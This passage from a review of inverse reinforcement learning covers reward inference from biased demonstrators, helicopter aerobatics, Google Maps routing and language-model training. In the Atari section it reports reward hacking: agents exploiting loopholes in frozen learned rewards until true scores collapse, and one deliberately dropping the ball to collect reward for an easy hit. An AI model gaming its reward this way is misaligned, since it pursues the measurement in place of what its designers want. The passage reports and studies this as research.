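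Chan and colleagues tested demonstrators with eight different biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions. The inference method was given the exact type and strength of each demonstrator's bias. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight biases led to better inference than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. This comparison favours the biases because it used the best strength found for each, and many other strengths made inference worse.

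A driving simulation shows how a driver's mistake can help identify its reward function. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four candidate reward functions. When it planned 7 steps ahead, all four led to much the same behaviour, a merge between two other cars. When it planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed made it leave the road to overtake the car in front. Inferring the reward from the 7-step driver's behaviour gave a log loss of 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 from treating the four candidates as equally likely. The 3-step driver's behaviour gave 0.690, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the true reward from 25 to 50 percent.

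Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single best-fitting reward. The estimated reward's cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.999 for the 3-step driver and only 0.350 for the 7-step driver. Planning with the 7-step estimate still gave a normalised return of 0.856 in the merging task, compared with 0.939 for the 3-step estimate. This roughly matches the theory of partial identifiability, which predicts that the parts of a reward left undetermined by behaviour often do little harm in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Chan and colleagues did not test the estimates in a different environment, where the theory predicts the most harm.

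They also proved that, in some tasks with one choice between two actions, an observer can learn nothing from rational behaviour about which candidate reward is true, but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. For example, a rational driver who prefers the quiet road takes it every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes it on 73 percent of trips if it is better by 1 and on nearly all of them if it is better by 10. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorems about inconsistent choices.

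Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, so that robots can learn more from them. This would be an unusual form of deliberate teaching, and the short-sighted driver's behaviour suggests it would be unwise on a real motorway.

### The cost of a wrong model

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference while assuming that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, as many IRL methods do. The results were sometimes worse than if the method had ignored the demonstrations, because a wrong model of the demonstrator can make the method confident in the wrong reward. If all 64 candidates remain equally likely, the true reward has a probability of 1.6 percent and the log loss is 4.2. A wrong model that reduced the probability to 0.1 percent would raise the log loss to 6.9.

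In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because a second reward was too far away for it to consider. A method that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice treated this as a choice between the two rewards and inferred that the nearer one could not be much smaller. Across the random environments, the harm from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

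However, an approximate model often helped. In many cases, a method that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. A method also did better when it assumed short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it. These results seem to fit Hong and colleagues' bound, in which the reward error stays in proportion to the model error, better than Skalse and Abate's worst cases. Chan and colleagues allowed only a small set of candidate rewards, which leaves little room for the extreme reward functions behind those worst cases.

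A method can also make wrong assumptions about which options a person considered. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a 20 by 20 grid with patches of lava. The person picks the best route from a limited list, but the robot wrongly assumes a different list. The researchers generated the lists at random, with 24 trials for each way in which the lists could differ, and measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual list.

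The loss was close to zero on average when both lists included the best route. It was 0.04 if the robot's list left out some of the person's options, and −0.04 if the robot's list had extra ones. A negative loss means the error happened to help. The average is provably zero if the person would demonstrate the same route from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped, because swapping them turns each loss into an equal gain. This symmetry comes from drawing the lists at random, and it does not hold between a designer's assumptions about people and people's real options.

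When the best route was missing from the person's list, the average loss was 0.228 if the robot's list contained all of the person's options, and 2.059 if it contained only some of them. In the second case, the median loss was still zero, but the loss in the worst trial was 24.7. A large loss can occur when, for example, the person has only two bad routes to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the other bad route is missing from the robot's list, and every alternative on that list is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava, when the person actually dislikes both.

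Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely but can still cause harm. In a further experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot took the person's failure to choose this route as evidence about lava, and lost 0.666 as a result.

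### Learning how people plan

Because assuming the wrong bias does so much damage, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Researchers can train the network to plan as the demonstrator does, then hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in a new task.

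Since any reward function provably fits any behaviour, a demonstrator's planner and rewards cannot both be learned from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues tested two versions of their method, both of which assumed that the demonstrator planned in the same way in every task. The first also assumed that the researchers knew the true reward in some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 of those and then inferred the reward in another 1,000. The second knew none of the rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

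The tasks were 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Of the 12 simulated demonstrators, one was optimal and five had a bias: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. It also shows the percentage of the optimal demonstrator's actions that each method predicted correctly after the walls of the grid moved.

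| Method | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Reward, average of all 12 | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87.3 | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 73.9 | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9 | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 88.5 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
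| Planner and rewards learned together, from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planning algorithm in place of the network | 98.1 | 71.9 | 25.7 |

On average, both learned planners beat the networks that assumed a fixed model of the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the exact algorithm did about ten percentage points better than any network when the demonstrator was optimal. They thought the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the demonstrator's bias improved it.

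The learned planners look somewhat better on average. The exact algorithm beat both of them for all six demonstrators without noise, but it earned only 8.7 percent of the maximum for the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, presumably because it was set up for much less noise. The learned planners never did that badly. Since real people are noisy in ways that nobody can specify in advance, this reliability might matter more than the ten points they lost.

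The row for the random start is the clearest experimental illustration of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. Without the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal, the method predicted actions better than any other, even in grids with new walls, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. The exact algorithm predicted actions least accurately but inferred the best reward. Choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have selected the one that inferred the worst reward. Accuracy is a rough measure here because several actions are often equally good in these grids, but the reward figures clearly show which method best inferred the demonstrator's goal.

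Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied the narrower problem of learning only what a person believes about the effects of their actions, assuming that the person chooses roughly Boltzmann-rationally given those beliefs. In one simulation, a user had to steer to a target on a 7 by 7 grid but was wrong about what the buttons did, so pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which assumed that the user knew the controls, failed to learn the user's reward. It recovered accurate rewards when Reddy and colleagues first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known targets and then supplied those beliefs to IRL.

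Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that learned the beliefs and the rewards at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as the explanation. Even with known rewards, a single task was not enough to identify the user's beliefs. If the user always heads for the same target, all their actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule this out, much as demonstrations in different environments narrow down a reward function.

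Reddy and colleagues' method and the first version of Shah and colleagues' method both rely on some tasks in which the researchers already know what the demonstrator wants. This is reasonable for driving to a known address, but much less so for choosing a career, where an observer who knew the person's goal would have little left to infer. Shah and colleagues' other version needs no known rewards, but researchers must assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

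### Pilots who expect a slower game

Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on people, using the game Lunar Lander. Twelve participants used three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and found it hard. The researchers wanted to know whether the participants' actions would have worked well in a game with different physics. They drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power and speed, and looked for the mixture of settings that best explained how the participants played.

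The method inferred that participants acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, whenever a participant fired a thruster, the program calculated where the lander would have gone in the slower game and took whichever action would bring the real lander closest to that point.

Each participant played 45 games with this help and 45 without it, and the researchers varied which came first. With help, people landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out", on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without it.

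This suggests that the inferred beliefs were at least useful. It is less clear whether they were accurate, since a person's true beliefs about thrusters can't be observed directly. The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone, and the study compared it only with no help. Comparing it with help that only slowed the lander would have been a better test. However, the beliefs inferred from each participant's own games matched those inferred from earlier participants, so the method was probably detecting something that people had in common.

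The researchers assigned the participants' goal, so the study supports the idea that a machine can learn one kind of human mistake when people's goal is already known. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated users to test the inference of unknown rewards.

### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used human demonstrations on a larger scale. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine rounds of each of nine Atari games, and the agent never saw the score. The agent began by copying the expert. A judge then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play, and a neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons. The researchers modeled the judge as choosing between clips by the Boltzmann rule, but answering at random 10 percent of the time. The agent trained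 on the learned reward while the judge continued to compare new clips, up to a total of 6,800 pairs, or about nine hours of work for a person.

In most runs, the judge was a program that used the hidden score, which made the experiments much faster. In the basic version, the demonstrations showed the agent how to play, but the reward came entirely from the comparisons. Another version added automatic comparisons in which a clip of the expert always beat a clip of the agent's early play. Only this version used the demonstrations as evidence about the reward, which makes it the closest to IRL.

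Demonstrations were essential in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, an agent that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single round, significantly improved results in the games that depended on them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method outperformed copying alone in seven of the nine games. Copying does badly in most Atari games, so a comparison with the expert is more informative. Using the automatic comparisons, the agent averaged 19 points in Pong to the expert's −8, and 1,200 in the racing game Enduro to the expert's 641. A learned reward can therefore let a machine outperform its demonstrator, as proponents of IRL claim, although much of the information came from the comparisons. But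 the agent fell far short of the expert in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored about 3,000 to the expert's 33,220, and in Seaquest, where it scored about 500 to the expert's 74,374.

As the theory predicts, a judge who always prefers the higher-scoring clip reveals which clip is better but not by how much. The judge gives the same answer whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. This partly explains the result in Seaquest, where a submarine can shoot enemies or collect divers and bring them to the surface. The comparisons didn't convey how much more the divers were worth, and the agent never learned to surface.

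Treating the expert as a model of good play also hurt the agent in some games. In Enduro, the expert was relatively poor, and the demonstrations limited the agent's performance. In Breakout, the automatic comparisons lowered the score because the expert had never used the best tactic, which is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall of bricks. The rule that the expert's clip is always better is a simple behavioural model, and it becomes false once the agent plays better than the expert.

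Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on frozen reward functions from their most successful runs. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents exploited loopholes in the learned reward and their true scores collapsed, a result that Leike and colleagues reproduce. In the other six games, the frozen rewards caused no such collapse, but they never did significantly better than rewards that were still being updated during training.

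When the judge continued to compare clips during training, such exploits did not last, because the judge marked them down as soon as they became common. This works only if the judge can recognise an exploit, which is fairly easy when the judge is a program with access to the score. The successful system also kept updating its objective during training, rather than inferring it once and then optimising it. The collapse in three games counts against using demonstrations to replace a specification, but the success with continued supervision is compatible with the weaker claim that demonstrations reduce a specification's errors.

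### Where human data differ

Artificial demonstrations are cheaper to collect than human ones, so it matters whether results from one carry over to the other. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) studied this for the family of methods that includes GAIL. They trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that the common practice of testing only on artificial data may favour algorithms that perform badly with human demonstrations.

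They studied imitation, so the agents could succeed without recovering anyone's true reward. But IRL learns from the same kinds of records, so the warning applies there too, most directly to rankings of methods such as Shah and colleagues' comparison of planners. The warning matters less for simulations that reveal a failure. If a method infers the opposite of what a simulated person wants, a designer has reason to worry about the method even if no real person behaves exactly like the simulation.

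Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of their Atari runs with contractors in place of the program, which let them compare human and artificial judges directly. Results with the contractors were better only in Beamrider, similar in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, close to the 10 percent that the method allowed for. Experiments with artificial errors showed that this error rate had little effect in most games but greatly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

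The rest of the gap came from systematic differences between what the contractors rewarded and what earned points in the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked the agent down for dying, which costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. Hitting the ball is usually a means to scoring, but the learned reward made it an end in itself, as the CoastRunners score had done with its targets. The agent could then sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

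## Inferred rewards in working machines: helicopters and route planning

Researchers have also used demonstrations to set objectives for real machines, where, unlike in a simulation, a badly inferred reward can do damage. Two of the best-documented cases are model helicopters that fly aerobatics and the route suggestions in Google Maps.

### Reward weights that were unsafe to fly

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) tried Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm on a radio-controlled helicopter weighing about 6 kilograms. The reward had 24 features, including the squared distance from the planned position, the squared size of each control input and the squared change in each input from one moment to the next. The balance between these features was critical. For example, without a penalty on changing the inputs,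 the controller switched rapidly between high and low values and the helicopter flew badly.

The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm, but many of the weights it proposed were unsafe to fly. The algorithm's guarantee covers the whole collection of policies it ends with, so a single policy in the collection can be terrible, though this hardly matters in a simulator.

The engineers therefore kept the comparison with the pilot but chose the weights themselves. When a feature of the helicopter's flight clearly differed from the pilot's, they raised or lowered its weight. For a forward flip, they spent about an hour adjusting the weights until the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty on changes in the inputs.

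In a manoeuvre called the tail-in funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail towards the centre. It flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres, while expert pilots can hold that accuracy for at most one or two. But people wrote the reward by hand and used the demonstrations only to guide their corrections to it.

### Inferring the manoeuvre a pilot intended

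Harder manoeuvres need a target path, which is difficult to write down. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Abbeel, Coates and Ng tried extensively to specify the path by hand and failed every time. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), they inferred it from demonstrations instead, and the helicopter flew the tic-toc at the first attempt.

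An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five attempts. Averaging these would not work, because the pilot's timing varied. If the helicopter is upright at a certain moment in one flip and upside down at the same moment in another, the average is a helicopter on its side. An average path may also be physically impossible to fly. The researchers therefore assumed that every attempt was an imperfect copy of one intended path:

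zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + bₜ + noise

yⱼ = z_τ(j) + dⱼ + noise

In the first equation, zₜ is the intended state of the helicopter at time t, including its controls, f is a rough model of how the helicopter flies, and bₜ is a correction to that model. In the second, yⱼ is the jth recorded point of an attempt, τ(j) is the corresponding moment in the intended manoeuvre, and dⱼ is a slow drift in position. The program alternates between estimating the intended path from the current alignment of the attempts and stretching or compressing the timing of each attempt to fit that path better.

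This is the kind of model of mistakes that Christiano considers essential for doing better than a demonstrator. It treats whatever the pilot's attempts have in common as intended, and variations in timing and position as errors. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that loops should be round. This process would not remove a mistake that the pilot made every time, so the researchers also supplied the kind of advice a novice pilot receives, such as to keep a flip in one place and a loop in a vertical plane.

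The reward then penalised deviations from the inferred path, roughly as follows:

Rₜ(s) = −Σ qᵢ(sᵢ − zₜ,ᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is one component of the helicopter's actual state, such as its height, and qᵢ is the weight on errors in that component. The engineers chose the form of the penalty, but the demonstrations helped them choose its parameters, according to a companion paper, *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of penalties worked well, probably because the target path was very close to one the helicopter could fly.

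Whether this counts as IRL depends partly on the definition. Abbeel and colleagues distinguish it from IRL because it extracts a path, not a reward function. *Technical Perspective*, which introduces the companion paper in *Communications of the ACM*, classes it as IRL because the path determines which flights earn a high reward. On either description, the inferred part is narrow. The reward specifies where the helicopter should be at each moment but not why, so if a tree stood in the way, the reward would not favour flying round it.

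### How the helicopter compared with its teacher

The helicopter usually followed the inferred path more consistently than the pilot did, but that comparison favours the machine, since following this path was the controller's whole task. The pilot's judgement is better evidence, because he knew what he had been trying to do. He agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations, though he was only one judge.

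Abbeel and colleagues also compared the new system with their own earlier one, which used a hand-written path. During rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 metres to 2.3. The new system also had a more accurate model of the helicopter's physics, so the inferred path may account for only part of the improvement. On the helicopter's first complete airshow, its typical distance from the target path was 3.29 metres. Adding data from its own flights to the physics model reduced this to 1.75 metres.

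For some manoeuvres, the engineers changed what the pilot had shown. If a helicopter's engine fails, a skilled pilot can let the air rushing past keep the rotor turning, then use the rotor's stored energy to slow down just before landing. The engineers took the pilot's best example of this last phase and slowed it further, so that the helicopter would finish with no horizontal speed. All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage. The pilot's demonstration gave the engineers a flyable path, which they improved using what they already knew about good landings.

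The helicopter also performed a manoeuvre called chaos, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis, after the pilot had demonstrated only ordinary flips. The engineers designed a new controller for this that ignored which way the nose pointed, then set the spin to 320 degrees per second, so the inferred reward did not transfer by itself.

### Learning the cost of every road

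*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a stretch of road, and each action is a turn onto another. Every stretch has a reward of zero or less, which acts as a penalty based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. The traveller supplies the destination, and the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty.

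The demonstrations were trips that people made over two weeks with navigation switched on. Google had removed identifying details from the data. The researchers used 110 million trips for training and 10 million from different dates for testing. The average drive was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 stretches of road.

At this scale, a reward function has a practical advantage over a copied policy. A policy needs a different set of directions for each of the 200 million possible destinations, while a single list of road rewards works for all of them. The inferred rewards therefore apply even to journeys that nobody demonstrated, as long as the roads are in the data. Engineers can calculate the rewards in advance and use a fast route-finding program to handle each request.

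Maximum-entropy IRL takes a lot of computation here because every training step has to account for all possible routes, including those that go round the block several times. It can also break down when rewards are too close to zero. Suppose every junction offers three ways on and every stretch of road has the same reward r. There are then 3ⁿ routes of n stretches, each with weight exp(nr), so their combined weight is (3eʳ)ⁿ. The total weight of routes of all lengths is finite only if r is below −ln 3, about −1.1. If r is higher, the number of routes grows with length faster than the weight of each one falls, and the model predicts a driver who never arrives. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and saw training become unstable as rewards approached zero.

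Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, avoids the problem by considering all routes only for the next H stretches of road. It first finds v⁰(s), the total reward of the single best route from each state s to the destination. It then repeats the following update H times, where s′ is the stretch of road that action a leads to:

Qʰ(s, a) = r(s, a) + vʰ⁻¹(s′)

vʰ(s) = ln Σ exp(Qʰ(s, a))

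The model driver chooses each of the next H turns with probability proportional to exp(Q), then follows the best route for the rest of the journey. As in maximum-entropy IRL, training adjusts the costs until the model's routes resemble the recorded ones.

The horizon H affects how the model values a turn that keeps several options open. Suppose a left turn leads to two good routes, each with a reward of −5, and a right turn leads to one. If the later choice falls within the horizon, the left turn is worth ln(2e⁻⁵) = −4.3, and the model predicts that two-thirds of drivers take it. If the later choice lies beyond the horizon, both turns are worth −5 and the model predicts an even split. Setting H to infinity gives maximum-entropy IRL, and setting it to zero gives a driver who always takes the best route. With a horizon of 10, the model produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent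 faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing nearby options and approximating the rest, though predictive accuracy alone is weak evidence for that.

### Results and where they came from

Worldwide, the fastest route exactly matched the one the driver took on 38.9 percent of drives. Adding penalties that engineers had set by hand for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8 percent. IRL raised it to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of 15.9 percent over the hand-set penalties. Barnes and colleagues also report a relative gain of 24.1 percent for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, but only in nine cities, because worldwide data were not available. The table gives exact matches in those cities as a percentage of trips.

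| Costs used to choose the route | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| IRL, weighted sum of features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| IRL, neural network | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| IRL, separate adjustment for each stretch of road | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| IRL, neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3 | 55.6 |

This is close to a direct test of the weak claim, since it compares inferred rewards with those of competent designers on a real task. The inferred rewards perform better, but all the IRL models began with the hand-set penalties and adjusted them.

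The assumed model of driver behaviour also affected the results. An older form of IRL that assumes drivers always take the best route, combined with a weighted sum of features, matched 42.4 percent of drives, slightly fewer than the hand-set penalties. Among the methods that allow for inconsistent choices, the algorithm made little difference. The new algorithm beat the next best by 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

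For driving, the weighted sum of features accounts for just over a third of the improvement over the hand-set penalties. Much of the rest depends on the worldwide model's roughly 360 million separate adjustments. The largest adjustments tended to reveal errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model cancelled the resulting penalty with a large positive adjustment. In Spokane, the map showed a blocked lane as drivable, and the model learned to avoid it.

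These corrections improve the routes, but they are not preferences. They do no harm while the reward is used with the map it was learned on. If somebody corrected the map in Nottingham without retraining the model, the leftover adjustment could make that road look better than it is.

The rewards also transferred poorly between places. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region, and each model did worse in other regions. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in map quality between regions could also contribute. They rejected the alternative of training in one small area and using the result worldwide, which would have taken fewer resources.

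### What agreement with drivers measures

When the system's route matches the driver's, it has predicted the driver's choice, but the route may still have been a poor one for the driver. The system scores a success even when it repeats a poor route that someone took by mistake. Barnes and colleagues did not report whether travellers arrived sooner or were more satisfied. They tried to remove poor routes from the data, but acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want.

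An exact match is also a demanding measure, since one different turn on a journey of 100 stretches counts as a failure. Barnes and colleagues measured overlap too, which is the number of stretches the two routes share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For driving worldwide, overlap rose from 69.1 percent with hand-set penalties to 72.1 percent with IRL, a much smaller relative gain than for exact matches.

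Another problem is that the drivers were using navigation, so they may have been following the app's suggestions. The recorded trips would then partly reflect Google's existing routing rules, and IRL would relearn those rules. The researchers removed trips that contained loops, had poor GPS data or were unusually long, but they describe no filter for trips that followed the app's suggestion and do not discuss the issue.

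Following the app cannot explain every route drivers took. Barnes and colleagues mention that a driver's route is often missing from the five or so that the Maps service returns for the same journey. But traffic may have changed since the trip, so this does not show how often drivers ignored the suggestion they saw. Trips made without navigation would be better evidence, as would an experiment that randomly varied the suggestions and then asked people which routes they liked.

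Tran and colleagues, who review research on route choice up to August 2026, explain what different tests can establish. Predicting new trips by the same population on the same roads tests predictive accuracy. Testing whether a reward transfers requires a change of setting, and testing whether a method has recovered people's preferences requires either a real intervention or data with known preferences. By this standard, the Google Maps results are strong evidence about prediction but not about preferences. Tran and colleagues find that the field still has limited evidence on real interventions and on transfer between road networks.

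They also warn that a flexible reward can absorb factors the analyst left out, including recording errors, congestion and routes the traveller could not take. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts state which routes are possible and how the data were recorded, and use machine learning for the parts that are too large or complicated to specify. In the Nottingham case, that would mean correcting the map instead of the reward.

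Individual drivers' preferences are not enough to account for congestion. A quiet road may be the best choice for each of a thousand drivers, but it will not stay quiet if an app sends them all down it. According to Tran and colleagues, predicting the result requires a separate model of how travellers affect one another. The inferred rewards also come only from people who travelled, so they leave out the wishes of those who live on the quiet road.

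### Why a known goal helps

Christiano's example of a narrow domain was driving from one place to another, and aerobatics is narrow in much the same way. In both cases a person states the main goal, since a traveller enters a destination and a pilot announces a flip before flying it. IRL only has to fill in details that are hard to put into numbers, such as how many minutes a smoother road is worth or exactly how a helicopter should move during a tic-toc.

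Fixing the goal also makes mistakes fairly easy to identify. Engineers can treat a pilot's sideways drift as unintended, or discard a trip that went in a loop, without objection. Discarding such trips would be harder to justify if the engineers wanted to learn why people go for a drive.

People can also notice and limit the remaining errors. A driver can ignore a bad suggestion, and the computer could control the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch. If the engineers saw the helicopter oscillate during a flight, they could change a weight. These safeguards do not require the inferred reward to be right in situations that nobody has seen.

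Planning a person's whole day is much harder, although researchers have applied similar methods to it. As Tran and colleagues explain, a model of daily activities has to cover where people go, why, for how long and with what commitments to the rest of the household, so it must explain their goals too. Someone who stays late at work every Tuesday may enjoy the work, need the overtime or be waiting to give a relative a lift home. A route planner can find a good way home in all three cases, but planning the person's week would require knowing which was true.

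## Experiments with language models

A language model often has to answer requests whose purpose nobody has stated precisely. Demonstrations are plentiful, since people have already written good answers to a vast number of questions. Developers mostly train models to copy these answers, but several research groups have also tried to infer a reward from them.

### How demonstrations enter training

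A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with good responses, which usually come from human experts but sometimes from a stronger model. For each token in these responses, SFT raises the probability that the model would write that token after the preceding ones.

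SFT is therefore behavioural cloning applied to text. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that its errors can accumulate in the same way.

Demonstrations show a language model how to respond, but the reward usually comes from another source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. For example, if a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, people would probably prefer a response that suggests a polite explanation to one that suggests saying "I was busy". The usual assumption is that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, with each response's score as its value. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score well. For mathematics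 and programming, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Inferring a reward from text

To apply IRL, researchers have to describe writing in terms of states and actions. They can treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, or treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. In the second case, the reward applies to the finished response.

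They also need a behavioural model. One that Zeng and colleagues describe assumes that the expert starts from some default way of responding, π₀, and departs from it where the reward makes this worthwhile:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the reward, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the default. In practice, π₀ is the model before training. The same formula describes the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which most of the methods below use.

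Suppose the original model gives a polite response 10 percent of the time and the expert does so 90 percent of the time. The odds of politeness are 81 times as high for the expert, so the formula gives politeness an extra reward of β ln 81, or about 4.4β. If the original model had been polite half the time, the extra reward would be only about 2.2β. If it had been polite 90 percent of the time, like the expert, the extra reward would be zero.

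The inferred reward therefore describes how the expert differs from a particular model. It doesn't include qualities that both already share, however much the expert values them. This does little harm if the penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. But a strong optimiser using the reward without that penalty would have no incentive to preserve the shared qualities.

Zeng and colleagues also note the limitation that the formula assumes a complete list of the available responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses. Most methods therefore compare the expert's responses with a sample of the model's own, often using a classifier, as adversarial IRL does.

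Wulfmeier and colleagues avoid the classifier by working token by token. For each token a in an expert's response, their method minimises

−ln π(a | s) + λ[ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

where s is the text before the token, s′ is the text after it, and v is a learned estimate of how valuable each text is. The first term alone is SFT. The brackets contain the reward that the policy and the values imply, in the same form that Cao and colleagues derived for every reward that fits a given policy. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT, and raising it ties each choice more closely to what can follow.

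The experiments covered models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and tasks such as summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems. With the T5 models, the gains from IRL over SFT were small but notable, and clearest in mathematics. IRL also kept the responses more varied. These results show that IRL can imitate better than SFT, but a better policy is not evidence that the implied reward captures what the experts wanted.

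### PARED: eight features and a classifier

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, designed a method whose reward people can inspect. They call it PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations). It treats each response as a complete trajectory and describes it with eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which another language model assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
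- the shares of the response that belong to each of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds in the texts
- the length in tokens

A simple classifier then estimates the probability D that a response came from the expert rather than the model being trained. It assigns a weight to each of 44 terms: the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair. The reward is ln D, so a response rated 90 percent likely to be the expert's gets −0.11, and one rated 10 percent likely gets −2.3.

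The model is then trained by reinforcement learning to write responses with a higher reward. As the model's responses change, PARED refits the classifier before scoring each new batch. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to recent responses and the matching demonstrations.

In the main experiment, the demonstrations were 4,000 responses by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own classifier. The model being trained was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues excluded the pairs where its choice changed with the order.

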